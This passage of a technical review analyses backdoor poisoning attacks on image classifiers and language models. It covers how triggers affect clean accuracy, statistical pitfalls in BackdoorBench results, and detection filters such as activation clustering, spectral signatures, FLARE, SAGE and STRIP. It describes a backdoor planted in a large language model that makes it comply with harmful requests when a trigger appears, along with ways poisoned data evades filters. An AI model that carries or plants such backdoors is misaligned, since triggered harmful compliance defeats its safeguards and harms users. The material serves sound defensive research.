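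Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the clean and triggered errors both shrink as fast as the clean error of a model trained without poisoned data. For bell-shaped data that vary in every direction, the squared length of the trigger then has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A shorter trigger doesn't meet this standard, but it may still reduce clean accuracy only slightly. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds. In the two-feature example, even $x_2=0.001$ would work, although $c$ would have to exceed 1,000 and even slight noise in $x_2$ would then ruin clean accuracy. The analysis assumes that the poisoned share stays fixed as the dataset grows, so it doesn't cover attacks with a constant number of poisoned examples.

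They tested the prediction by putting a square patch on CIFAR-10 images. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, explain why a weak trigger can do more harm to clean accuracy than a strong one. They studied linear classifiers with about as many input dimensions as training examples. For a weight vector $\theta$, with class averages at $\pm\mu$ and noise of covariance $\mathbf{C}$,

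$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \mathbf{C}\,\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Poisoned examples with a weak trigger look much like normal examples with wrong labels, and they reduce the weight that the classifier puts on the real difference between the classes. With unlimited data this would hardly matter, because the numerator and denominator would shrink together. With limited data, part of the denominator is random error in the estimated weights and doesn't shrink with the rest. In a calculation based on two classes of CIFAR-10, that part was about 20% of the variance. A strong trigger sets the poisoned examples so far apart that the classifier can fit them with little effect on anything else.

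In Flynn and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, even with ResNet-18, a standard deep network that the theory doesn't cover. Attack success rose at first and then fell. The apparent contradiction with Wang and colleagues arises because Flynn and colleagues kept the test-time trigger fixed. In the two-feature example, training with $x_2=20$ requires only that $c$ exceed 0.05. If the attacker can later set $x_2$ only to 2, the trigger adds little more than 0.1 to the score, which is too little to overcome the −1.

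With unlimited data, a backdoor can leave average clean accuracy almost unchanged. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* solves the case of a single neuron exactly and finds that clean accuracy changes only with the square of the poisoned share $\pi$, so halving $\pi$ cuts the lost accuracy to about a quarter. False labels make the target label slightly more common in training, so the classifier leans towards it. This raises accuracy on the target class and lowers it on the other, and the main effect cancels out in the average.

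Accuracy by class would give a defender a first-order sign of the attack, although the paper concludes that no such sign exists. According to its formulas, if a linear classifier starts at 93% accuracy and the attacker poisons 5% of one class with a weak trigger, accuracy on that class falls by roughly 1.5 points and accuracy on the target class rises by slightly less.

### Triggers that resemble normal data

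All these results assume that triggered inputs are distinct from normal ones. When a trigger resembles something that normal inputs already contain, adding it no longer moves an input into a region that normal inputs leave unused. The model then loses accuracy on normal inputs that contain the same pattern but have a different correct label, as in the half-point example. If the pattern already occurs with the target label, clean accuracy may not fall. Khaddaj and colleagues' example of adding hats to correctly labelled cats comes close to this case, since the poisoned pictures conflict with few others.

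The same resemblance makes the trigger hard to identify. Manoj and Blum could prove that adversarial training exposes poison because they gave the learner a list of possible triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs some assumption of this kind, and that each one fails in its own way:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's activations | An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in |
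| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat is large and looks natural |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones | Correctly labelled poisoned examples may help |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poison suffice for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. If $g(k)$ is the model's average output on inputs with a certain feature after training on $k$ examples that contain it, the feature's strength is

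$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

If another feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. The assumption that the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature held in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and the network had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Measuring with smaller random subsets of the data solved the problem.

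Strength by this definition can also arise without bad intent. For example, a few photographs of a rare dog breed quickly improve a network's answers on that breed. Learning from a handful of examples helps clean accuracy, so a defender can't simply remove that capacity.

### Models with little capacity

A small or tightly constrained model may be unable to represent the extra rule. If a classifier could use only $x_1$, it could not distinguish the poisoned examples from ordinary −1 inputs with the wrong label. As long as correctly labeled examples outnumbered them, it would still output −1. The attack would fail, and clean accuracy would survive because the model had not learned the backdoor.

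*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* compares a linear classifier with one that can also learn a quadratic response to the trigger. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong to keep the same success rate against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the quadratic one. On artificial data modelled on the handwritten digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 15% of the time against the linear classifier and 97% of the time against the quadratic one. The poisoning did not affect clean accuracy in either classifier.

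Experiments with ordinary classifiers support the same conclusion. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that a classifier must become more complex to learn a backdoor, unless it is already highly complex. Strong regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, slowed backdoor learning. *SoK* (2023), a systematic set of tests on image classifiers, found that models with more capacity were more vulnerable.

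In the same tests, however, the loss in clean accuracy grew with the share of poisoned images and tended to be worse for stronger models and larger datasets. This complicates the idea that spare capacity protects clean accuracy, since a stronger model should have more room for a separate rule. Even with that room, training may not find one that leaves predictions on normal inputs unchanged.

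## What injection costs in clean accuracy when measured

Studies of backdoor attacks often report that clean accuracy hardly changes. In the broadest set of measurements on a standard image classifier, six of the eight attacks tested reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point when attackers poisoned 1% of the training images. When they poisoned 10%, the loss ranged from 0.4 points to more than nine. Many published comparisons are too small or too loosely matched to reveal a loss of a point or two, so their reports of "no measurable drop" are weak evidence that accuracy was preserved.

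### What a fair comparison needs

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting how much an attack changes clean accuracy. This requires comparing the attacked model with one that differs only in lacking the backdoor. The two models need the same architecture, number of passes through the data and learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a common test bed for backdoor attacks and defences. Its supplementary material includes two attacks on ImageNet, each with 0.1% of the images poisoned. The backdoored networks scored 69.21% and 69.24% on clean images, which Wu and colleagues describe as a slight drop from 72.33%. However, the 72.33% comes from a public leaderboard, not from a network they trained. The two attacks used different triggers and succeeded 76% and 99% of the time, yet the clean accuracies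 are almost identical, so this training procedure most likely gives about 69% with or without a backdoor.

Even with a well-matched model, the result depends on which test images the researchers happen to use. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on its own random sample of $n$ inputs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

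For two models with about 95% accuracy, each tested on 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.31 percentage points. A measured difference usually falls within two standard errors of the true one, so a backdoor that has no effect on clean accuracy could appear to lower or raise it by 0.6 points.

Researchers normally test both models on the same images, which helps because a hard image tends to be hard for both. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the untouched model alone is right on $b$ images and the backdoored model alone is right on $c$, then

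$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

If the two models disagree in this way on 400 of 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. Researchers could report $b$ and $c$ without extra work.

A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench and the extended edition (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both give accuracies for an untouched PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image network, on the same four datasets:

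| Dataset | Untouched, 2022 | Untouched, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.90 | 93.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.51 | 70.97 |
| German traffic signs | 98.46 | 98.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.28 | 57.81 |

Neither set of networks had a backdoor, but the scores differ by 0.25 to 0.53 points. Changes to the training code may account for part of this. A drop of that size between one backdoored network and one clean network is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor reduced clean accuracy. Researchers need to train networks from several seeds with the backdoor and several without it to draw conclusions about an injection method rather than a single model.

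Studies that report clean accuracy also need to report attack success, because clean accuracy can't measure a backdoor's effect if the attack failed. In one BackdoorBench run, an EfficientNet-B3 network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data had a clean accuracy of 65.6%, slightly above the 64.7% of the same architecture trained on clean data. The trigger worked only 5.9% of the time, so the network barely had a backdoor that could affect its accuracy.

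### A three-point drop on 100 questions

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. The model has a memory component that looks up stored values for short sequences of tokens and adds them to the model's computation. They changed only the parameters that control how those values enter the computation, which make up 0.019% of the total. The model complied with 64% of 50 harmful requests with the trigger and none without it.

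To check ordinary performance, Fogel and colleagues asked the untouched and backdoored models 100 factual questions without the trigger. The untouched model answered 87% correctly and the backdoored one 84%. They attribute the difference to normal sampling noise and conclude that ordinary performance is largely preserved.

They are right that noise could explain the difference, but the conclusion goes further than the data. By the formula for independent samples, the standard error is

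$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87\times0.13+0.84\times0.16}{100}}\approx 0.050$$

or five percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about seven points to a loss of about 13. The result is compatible with no loss at all, but also with a loss of ten points, which most users would notice.

Both models answered the same questions, so the paired formula would be better, but it requires the number of questions on which they disagreed. The standard error is 1.7 points if the backdoored model failed three questions that the untouched one got right and nothing else changed, and 5.4 points if the two models failed on entirely different questions. Even in the first case, the evidence for a loss would be weak, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

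Scores on the same test also move easily. Adding the trigger to the questions raised the untouched model's score from 87% to 90%, although the trigger was a meaningless string that nobody had trained this model to recognise. The test would need 1,100 questions for a three-point difference to equal two standard errors, and more than 9,000 for a one-point difference to do so.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a model that detects faults in a simulated power grid. Its accuracy was 0.87 without a backdoor and 0.84 with one, averaged over several target classes and attack settings. They consider the loss minimal, but if the drop is real, the backdoored model makes almost a quarter more errors. They give neither the number of test cases nor the variation between training runs, so readers can't tell how much of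 the drop is noise.

### Eight attacks on one network

BackdoorBench combines eight attacks with five network architectures, four datasets and five shares of poisoned data, which makes 800 combinations before any defence is applied. The supplement gives full results for CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. The drops below are for PreAct-ResNet18, which scored 93.90% without a backdoor. Drops are in percentage points, and success rates are in per cent.

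| Attack | Trigger | Drop, 1% poisoned | Drop, 5% | Drop, 10% | Success, 1% | Success, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square in a corner | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 94.9 | 99.9 |
| Low frequency | Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 86.5 | 99.3 |
| Sample-specific | Hidden pattern that varies by image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 73.4 | 97.9 |
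| Label-consistent | Patch on correctly labelled images | 0.1 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 90.6 | 99.9 |
| SIG | Wave pattern on correctly labelled images | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 83.4 | 98.3 |
| Input-aware | Visible pattern generated for each image | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 79.2 | 98.3 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 89.7 |

With independent samples, the standard error of each drop would be about 0.34 points, so many of these drops are too small to distinguish from zero individually. All 24 are losses, but Wu and colleagues calculated them all against the same untouched network, trained from a single seed. If that network's accuracy was slightly high by chance, all 24 drops are slightly too large. With the 2024 figure of 93.65% as the baseline, four of them would become gains.

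When BadNets poisoned only 0.1% of the images, its trigger worked 1.2% of the time, so the network had barely learned the backdoor. The network's clean accuracy was still 0.3 points below the untouched network's, which is another indication of the noise in these measurements.

Poisoning more of the images has a much clearer effect. As the poisoned share rose from 1% to 10%, the drop in clean accuracy from BadNets more than tripled. The blended attack also lowered clean accuracy more at 10%, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden would have little reason to poison that many. At 1%, it already succeeded 95% of the time, and its effect on clean accuracy was too small to measure.

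BadNets lowered clean accuracy more than the blended attack at every share in the table, even though its trigger covers only a few pixels. This may be because photographs with a white background already have a white corner, so the network would tend to give some of them the target label, as the theory predicts when a trigger resembles ordinary content. A test on German traffic signs fits this explanation. A one-pixel patch lowered PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy by 2.5 points, while a patch five pixels wide, which is less likely to occur by chance, lowered it by 0.6. But in VGG-19, an older and larger design, accuracy varied between 94.4% and 96.2% regardless of patch size. The explanation is therefore tentative, and single runs can differ by almost two points for no obvious reason.

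### When poison fills a whole class

The label-consistent and SIG attacks lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points when 5% of the data was poisoned, but by more than nine points when 10% was. Wu and colleagues observe that a network fits clean images less well once the poisoned share passes some threshold. For the label-consistent attack, accuracy on a set of clean training images fell from 99% at 5% poisoning to 92% at 10%.

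A more specific cause may be that the training data included no normal images of the target class, "airplane". CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of its ten classes. Both attacks are clean-label, so they add the trigger only to images of the target class. Poisoning 10% of the data therefore puts the trigger on every airplane, and the network can learn that an image without the trigger is not an airplane.

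If the network then failed on every normal airplane and did as well as before on the other nine classes, its accuracy would be nine tenths of the untouched network's. The published figures match this closely, in per cent:

| Network | Untouched | Nine tenths of that | Label-consistent | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 93.9 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| VGG-19 | 91.4 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
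| DenseNet-161 | 86.8 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 84.4 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.0 |

EfficientNet-B3's clean accuracy under the SIG attack was 58.1%, close to the predicted 58.2%. It was 62.1% under the label-consistent attack, which failed to plant a working backdoor in the model.

The nine-point loss is therefore probably a result of this experimental setting and not a general effect of clean-label attacks. With half as much poison, 2,500 normal airplanes remained in the training data and the loss almost disappeared. According to the supplement, these attacks may not suit high poisoning shares, because there must be fewer poisoned images than images in the target class. An attacker would have good reason to stay below that limit, since even a casual check would reveal a classifier that can't recognise airplanes.

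### Losses and gains from different training

WaNet and the input-aware attack are the only two of the eight attacks in which the attacker controls training. They are also the only two that lower clean accuracy by more than two points at every poisoning rate in the table. WaNet's results don't fit the explanation that more elaborate triggers cause the loss. With 1% of the data poisoned, its trigger worked only 12.6% of the time, yet clean accuracy fell 3.3 points. With 10% poisoned, the trigger worked 90% of the time and clean accuracy fell less.

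These two attacks used a different learning-rate schedule from the other six, which probably explains much of the loss. When Wu and colleagues trained the 1% WaNet network further on a small set of clean images, its accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.6%, close to the untouched network's. The network had hardly any backdoor to remove, so the gain apparently came from better training. A fair baseline for WaNet would be an untouched network trained on WaNet's own schedule.

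The same mismatch can make a backdoor appear to improve a network. An untouched EfficientNet-B3 scored only 64.7% on CIFAR-10, because Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch without the usual refinements. With the input-aware attack and 10% of the data poisoned, it scored 70.0%, and the backdoor worked 95% of the time. With WaNet and 5% poisoned, it scored 75.4%, almost 11 points above the untouched network, although that backdoor failed. The schedule evidently suited this network better, but not MobileNetV3-Large, which lost almost ten points under the input-aware attack with 5% poisoned.

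Other networks showed smaller gains in clean accuracy, including the road-sign network with the flower sticker and the watermarked CIFAR-10 networks. These gains were all below half a percentage point, well within the usual difference between two networks trained without a backdoor or watermark.

### Larger networks and larger edits

BackdoorBench gives little support for the idea that small networks lose more accuracy because they have less spare capacity for a second task. For the first four attacks in the table of drops, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average loss was 1.2 points for PreAct-ResNet18, 1.8 for MobileNetV3-Large, 1.9 for VGG-19 and 2.0 for DenseNet-161. MobileNetV3-Large is far smaller than VGG-19 and DenseNet-161, but its average loss was no larger. The differences between the averages are too small to rank the networks from single runs.

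ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, lost 2.0 points of clean accuracy to BadNets, 0.3 to the sample-specific attack and 0.1 to the blended one. EfficientNet-B3's results can't be used to measure small losses, because under the blended attack its accuracy was lower with 5% of the data poisoned (60.0%) than with 10% (65.1%).

The supplement also covers BERT, a language model that Wu and colleagues trained to classify text. Its backdoored versions were 82% to 93% accurate on clean text, with attack success rates of 89% to 99%. The results table doesn't include versions without backdoors, so these figures can't show whether the backdoors reduced clean accuracy.

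How much of a model the attacker changes may matter more than its size. Besides the Qwen experiment, Fogel and colleagues attacked a small language model with 14.2 million parameters and the same general kind of memory. They trained it on an artificial task with five possible answers, which the untouched model got right every time. They then ran each of three versions of the attack with three seeds:

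| What the attack could change | Average attack success (%) | Clean accuracy in the three runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that control how memory enters the computation | 90.3 | 99.3, 96.9, 99.4 |
| The same, plus 72 rows of stored values | 96.6 | 99.8, 99.6, 99.5 |
| The same, plus about 39,000 rows | 95.9 | 88.8, 89.4, 89.7 |

The trigger's tokens, which never occur in the ordinary data, look up the 72 rows. Changing these rows gave the attack a precise place to store its response. Allowing 39,000 rows to change lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points, presumably because ordinary inputs use many of the same rows, and did not make the attack more successful. These results agree with the spare-capacity explanation.

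The first row of the table also shows why it is useful to run several seeds. Two runs lost about 0.7 points and the third lost 3.2, so Fogel and colleagues might have reported either figure if they had run the attack only once. They also chose which saved version of each model to test by its performance on separate development data, counting clean accuracy twice as much as attack success. A real attacker could do the same and deliver only the best of many attempts, so average losses may overstate what a buyer would see.

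Planting many triggers may also lower clean accuracy more than planting a few. The defence with 1,000 decoy faces reduced accuracy far more than the trapdoors did, but the task and training were also different.

### Changes that accuracy doesn't measure

A backdoor may activate when nobody has used the trigger. In Fogel and colleagues' small model, the version with 72 changed rows gave the attacker's answer to 0.1% of trigger-free inputs, or about two in 2,000, while the untouched model never did. These accidental activations lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect with 10,000 test images. But if the rate from this artificial task held, a service that handled a million requests a day would accidentally give the attacker's answer about 1,000 times a day.

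They found no sign of accidental activation in Qwen. Without the trigger, the backdoored model complied with one of 115 harmful requests in one test, compared with two for the untouched model, and with none of 50 in the other. These samples are small as well. A model that complied with 6% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 50 in a row:

$$(1-0.06)^{50}\approx 0.045$$

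A backdoor can also respond to patterns its maker did not choose. In the 2022 experiments, a network trained on a faint blended picture also responded to a stronger version of it. The sample-specific attack hides a string of text in each image, and many other strings of the same length were likely to work too. In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to patches in the bottom corners. This difference between corners disappeared on CIFAR-100.

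Wu and colleagues point out that using a backdoor as a watermark to prove ownership of a model assumes that only the owner's trigger works. If many others work, a rival could present one of them as evidence of ownership. Publishing a commitment to the trigger beforehand, as the watermark's designers proposed, should make this harder.

Wu and colleagues counted how often a network classified a training image correctly and then misclassified it after the next pass through the data. For clean images, the counts looked similar across three attacks and all five poisoning rates, including rates so low that the backdoor hardly formed. By this measure, poisoning did little to disrupt learning of the main task.

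The 2024 edition gives one result that points the other way. The researchers measured the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly it rises when someone changes the network's parameters slightly. Near a minimum, a change of length $r$ in the most sensitive direction raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,r^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Most of the backdoored networks had a fairly flat loss on clean images, but for WaNet $\lambda_{\max}$ was 176.2. By this approximation, a change of length 0.1 would raise its loss by about 0.9, which is large for a classifier that gets over 90% of images right. Such a network might lose more accuracy than others if a user later compressed or adjusted it. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that backdoors can affect how a network learns clean images. WaNet's different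 training schedule could also be responsible.

The transfer tests on trapdoored networks showed that clean accuracy does not indicate how a network handles slightly altered images. It also does not measure confidence, so a classifier that gives the right label a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. In their small-model attack, Fogel and colleagues penalised any change to the untouched model's probabilities on trigger-free inputs, to preserve these as well as its top answers. Without this penalty, a model could give its correct answers lower probabilities while its clean accuracy stayed the same. A hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor would then have to review more of them.

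## Detecting backdoors in training data and in incoming inputs

Clean accuracy is little help in detecting a backdoor, so defenders look for other signs. Poisoned examples may stand out in the training set, and inputs with the trigger may stand out when they reach the running model. Defenders can also use different methods to inspect the model's parameters.

A company that trains its own network on outside data can search that data for poisoned examples before deploying the network. A customer who buys a finished network usually has no training set to search but, as Guo and colleagues point out, can still monitor the network's inputs and outputs and test it on their own clean examples. Searching the training data won't reveal a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the finished network's parameters, whereas filtering inputs doesn't depend on how the backdoor got into the network.

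### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a method that needs only the training set, with no verified examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, poison included, then runs every training example through it and records the activation vector of the last hidden layer. The remaining steps treat each label separately:

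1. Collect the activation vectors of all examples with that label.
2. Compress each vector to ten numbers, because distances between very long vectors are a poor guide to similarity.
3. Split the compressed vectors into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each vector to the nearer one.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

Poisoned examples stand out because the network labels them using different features than it uses for clean examples with the same label. It labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of such signs, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker that label because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. The two images therefore produce different activation vectors.

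The groups must be checked for poisoning because k-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The most reliable was to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. The new network mostly assigns clean examples their given label and poisoned examples the label of their original class. Two faster tests check whether one group is much smaller than the other and how cleanly the data fall into two groups, as measured by a silhouette score.

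On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, the method correctly identified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method made no mistakes on American road signs or film reviews.

The faster tests, which used group sizes and silhouette scores, were weaker. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 30% of the warning signs, the two groups contained 29% and 71% of the examples, but some clean classes also split 30 to 70. The silhouette score for warning signs was 0.09 with or without the poison. Only retraining detected the attack, and retraining for every suspect group takes a lot of computation.

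### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start with a network trained on the suspect data. For each label, they average the activation vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer and subtract this average, $\bar R$, from each vector. They then find the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most and give each example an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

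The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. The defender removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they think likely.

If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and the averages of its clean and poisoned vectors differ by $\Delta$, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ to the variance along the line between them. When this outweighs the natural variation within the class, $v$ turns towards that line and the poisoned examples get high scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups, apart from a share of less than $\varepsilon$ of each, if

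$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With 10% of a class poisoned, the averages must be 7.7 standard deviations apart. With 1% poisoned, they must be 24.5 apart. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method may work at smaller distances, but it shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find.

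The paper's main results cover 16 attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Before filtering, the triggers worked 74% to 99.9% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the highest rate was 8.3%, and a network trained on clean data gave the same wrong answer 8.0% of the time. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points. Filtering could work even when it missed some poisoned images. In one case it left 57 of 250 in place, but the attack succeeded only 2% of the time after retraining.

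The filter also removes many clean images. The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so the published algorithm removes examples from every class. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 would delete 7,500 images in total.

### When poisoned examples don't stand out

Both methods assume that a network represents the clean and poisoned examples of a label differently. Tran and colleagues described the spectral signature as a property of all known backdoor attacks. A year later, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presented an attack whose poisoned images had almost the same activations as clean images of the target class. In the paper's tests, the spectral signature filter searched only the target class, which contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The filter flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of those were poisoned. Picking 135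 images at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of the class than the clean ones did.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The method detected 99.5% of the poisoned images in a BadNets attack, but none when the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image. It also detected none in a label-consistent attack, which had poisoned the whole target class, as in the BackdoorBench tests, and left no clean examples for comparison.

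Activation clustering also found almost no poisoned examples in all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves each class to the next label. Hou and colleagues attribute this to an assumption behind most filters, that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features. In an all-to-all attack the network has to recognise both the trigger and the object, so the poisoned examples are no easier to learn than the rest. This can't be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues' method was almost perfect against the same kind of attack on MNIST. The harder images or the larger network presumably also mattered.

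Unequal class sizes also make detection harder. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) relabelled MNIST images from small classes as the one large class. Activation clustering found 62% of the relabelled images when the large class was twice the size of the others, but 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. They propose testing each example separately by adding random noise to it many times and measuring how much the predicted probabilities change, assuming that a trigger keeps them steady. This method requires verified clean examples to determine how much change is normal.

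### Two recent filters compared

*FLARE* combines evidence from all the hidden layers, because Hou and colleagues found that the depth at which poisoned and clean examples separate varies between attacks. FLARE takes the most unusual value from each feature map, the grid of numbers that one filter in a layer produces, and joins these values into one long vector per example. It then splits the dataset into two clusters and removes the one that holds together better as the density required for a cluster increases, since examples that share a trigger should be tightly clustered.

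In its designers' tests on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other. It wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the clean images. Clean accuracy after retraining was usually 93% to 94%, but it was 84.6% for the label-consistent attack because FLARE removed the entire target class along with all the poisoned images.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a different position. Their defender has already verified a few training examples, some clean and some poisoned. For CIFAR-10 they used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate image collection, CIFAR-100, converts every image into a vector $z$. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned by comparing it with the verified images:

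$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \cos(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau \cos(z_i,z_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and the scale $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 images scores 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE removes only images that are clearly closer to the two poisoned images.

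Han and colleagues tested both filters on four clean-label backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set. Narcissus computes a trigger without access to the victim's full training set. The three Wicked attacks use older triggers but choose carefully which images to poison. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent:

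| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 95.2 | 13.1 / 92.8 | 4.3 / 90.2 | 4.5 / 53.6 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 / 94.7 | 27.2 / 94.9 | 89.2 / 94.7 | 7.0 / 55.1 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 / 94.7 | 46.2 / 94.7 | 93.8 / 94.5 | 10.2 / 45.9 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 / 94.5 | 34.0 / 94.0 | 93.8 / 94.1 | 7.2 / 49.4 |

SAGE lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points on Narcissus and by at most 0.5 on the other attacks. But a trigger that still works 27% to 46% of the time is a serious threat, since an attacker can often try more than once. FLARE weakened all four attacks more than SAGE did, but it left the classifier unusable.

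Han and colleagues attribute FLARE's low accuracy to the amount of data it discarded, but they don't report that amount. It was probably a great deal, or most of several classes, because another filter in their paper deleted about 40% of CIFAR-10 in a different test and the retrained network was still 88% accurate. FLARE's designers had tested it with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, so a 1% poisoning rate was outside that range. They also found it sensitive to its settings. Raising one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 made it flag 34% of the clean images in the label-consistent attack.

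SAGE's main drawback is the effort of verification. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that kept their correct labels. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, finding two takes about 1,400 inspections on average. The same inspector would also pass some poisoned images as clean, so in a target class with 10% poison, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that at least one of the two "clean" references is poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a poisoned reference, or against attackers who make their poisoned images more varied to avoid it.

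### Blending incoming inputs

A defender who has only the running model can test each input as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the input with other images, one at a time, and examines the model's predictions. Blending a clean picture of an 8 with a 3 or a 5 confuses a digit classifier. If the 8 contains a trigger, the classifier tends to give the target label whatever the other image is, because the trigger is still visible in the blend.

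STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over $N$ blends:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$ for blend $n$. A prediction that the model is certain of has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1. STRIP flags inputs whose average is unusually low. Gao and colleagues describe this as measuring how much the predicted labels vary, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. If it confidently gave every blend a different label, $H$ would still be 0.

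To use STRIP, the defender needs some clean images for blending and for setting the threshold, but no access to the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the entropies of clean images and set the threshold so that about 1% of clean images would fall below it. With 100 blends per input, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in four of five tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on MNIST digits, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text gives a miss rate below 1% for every case.

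For traffic signs, ten blends were enough. Running them took another 6.1 milliseconds, on top of 4.6 for the original prediction.

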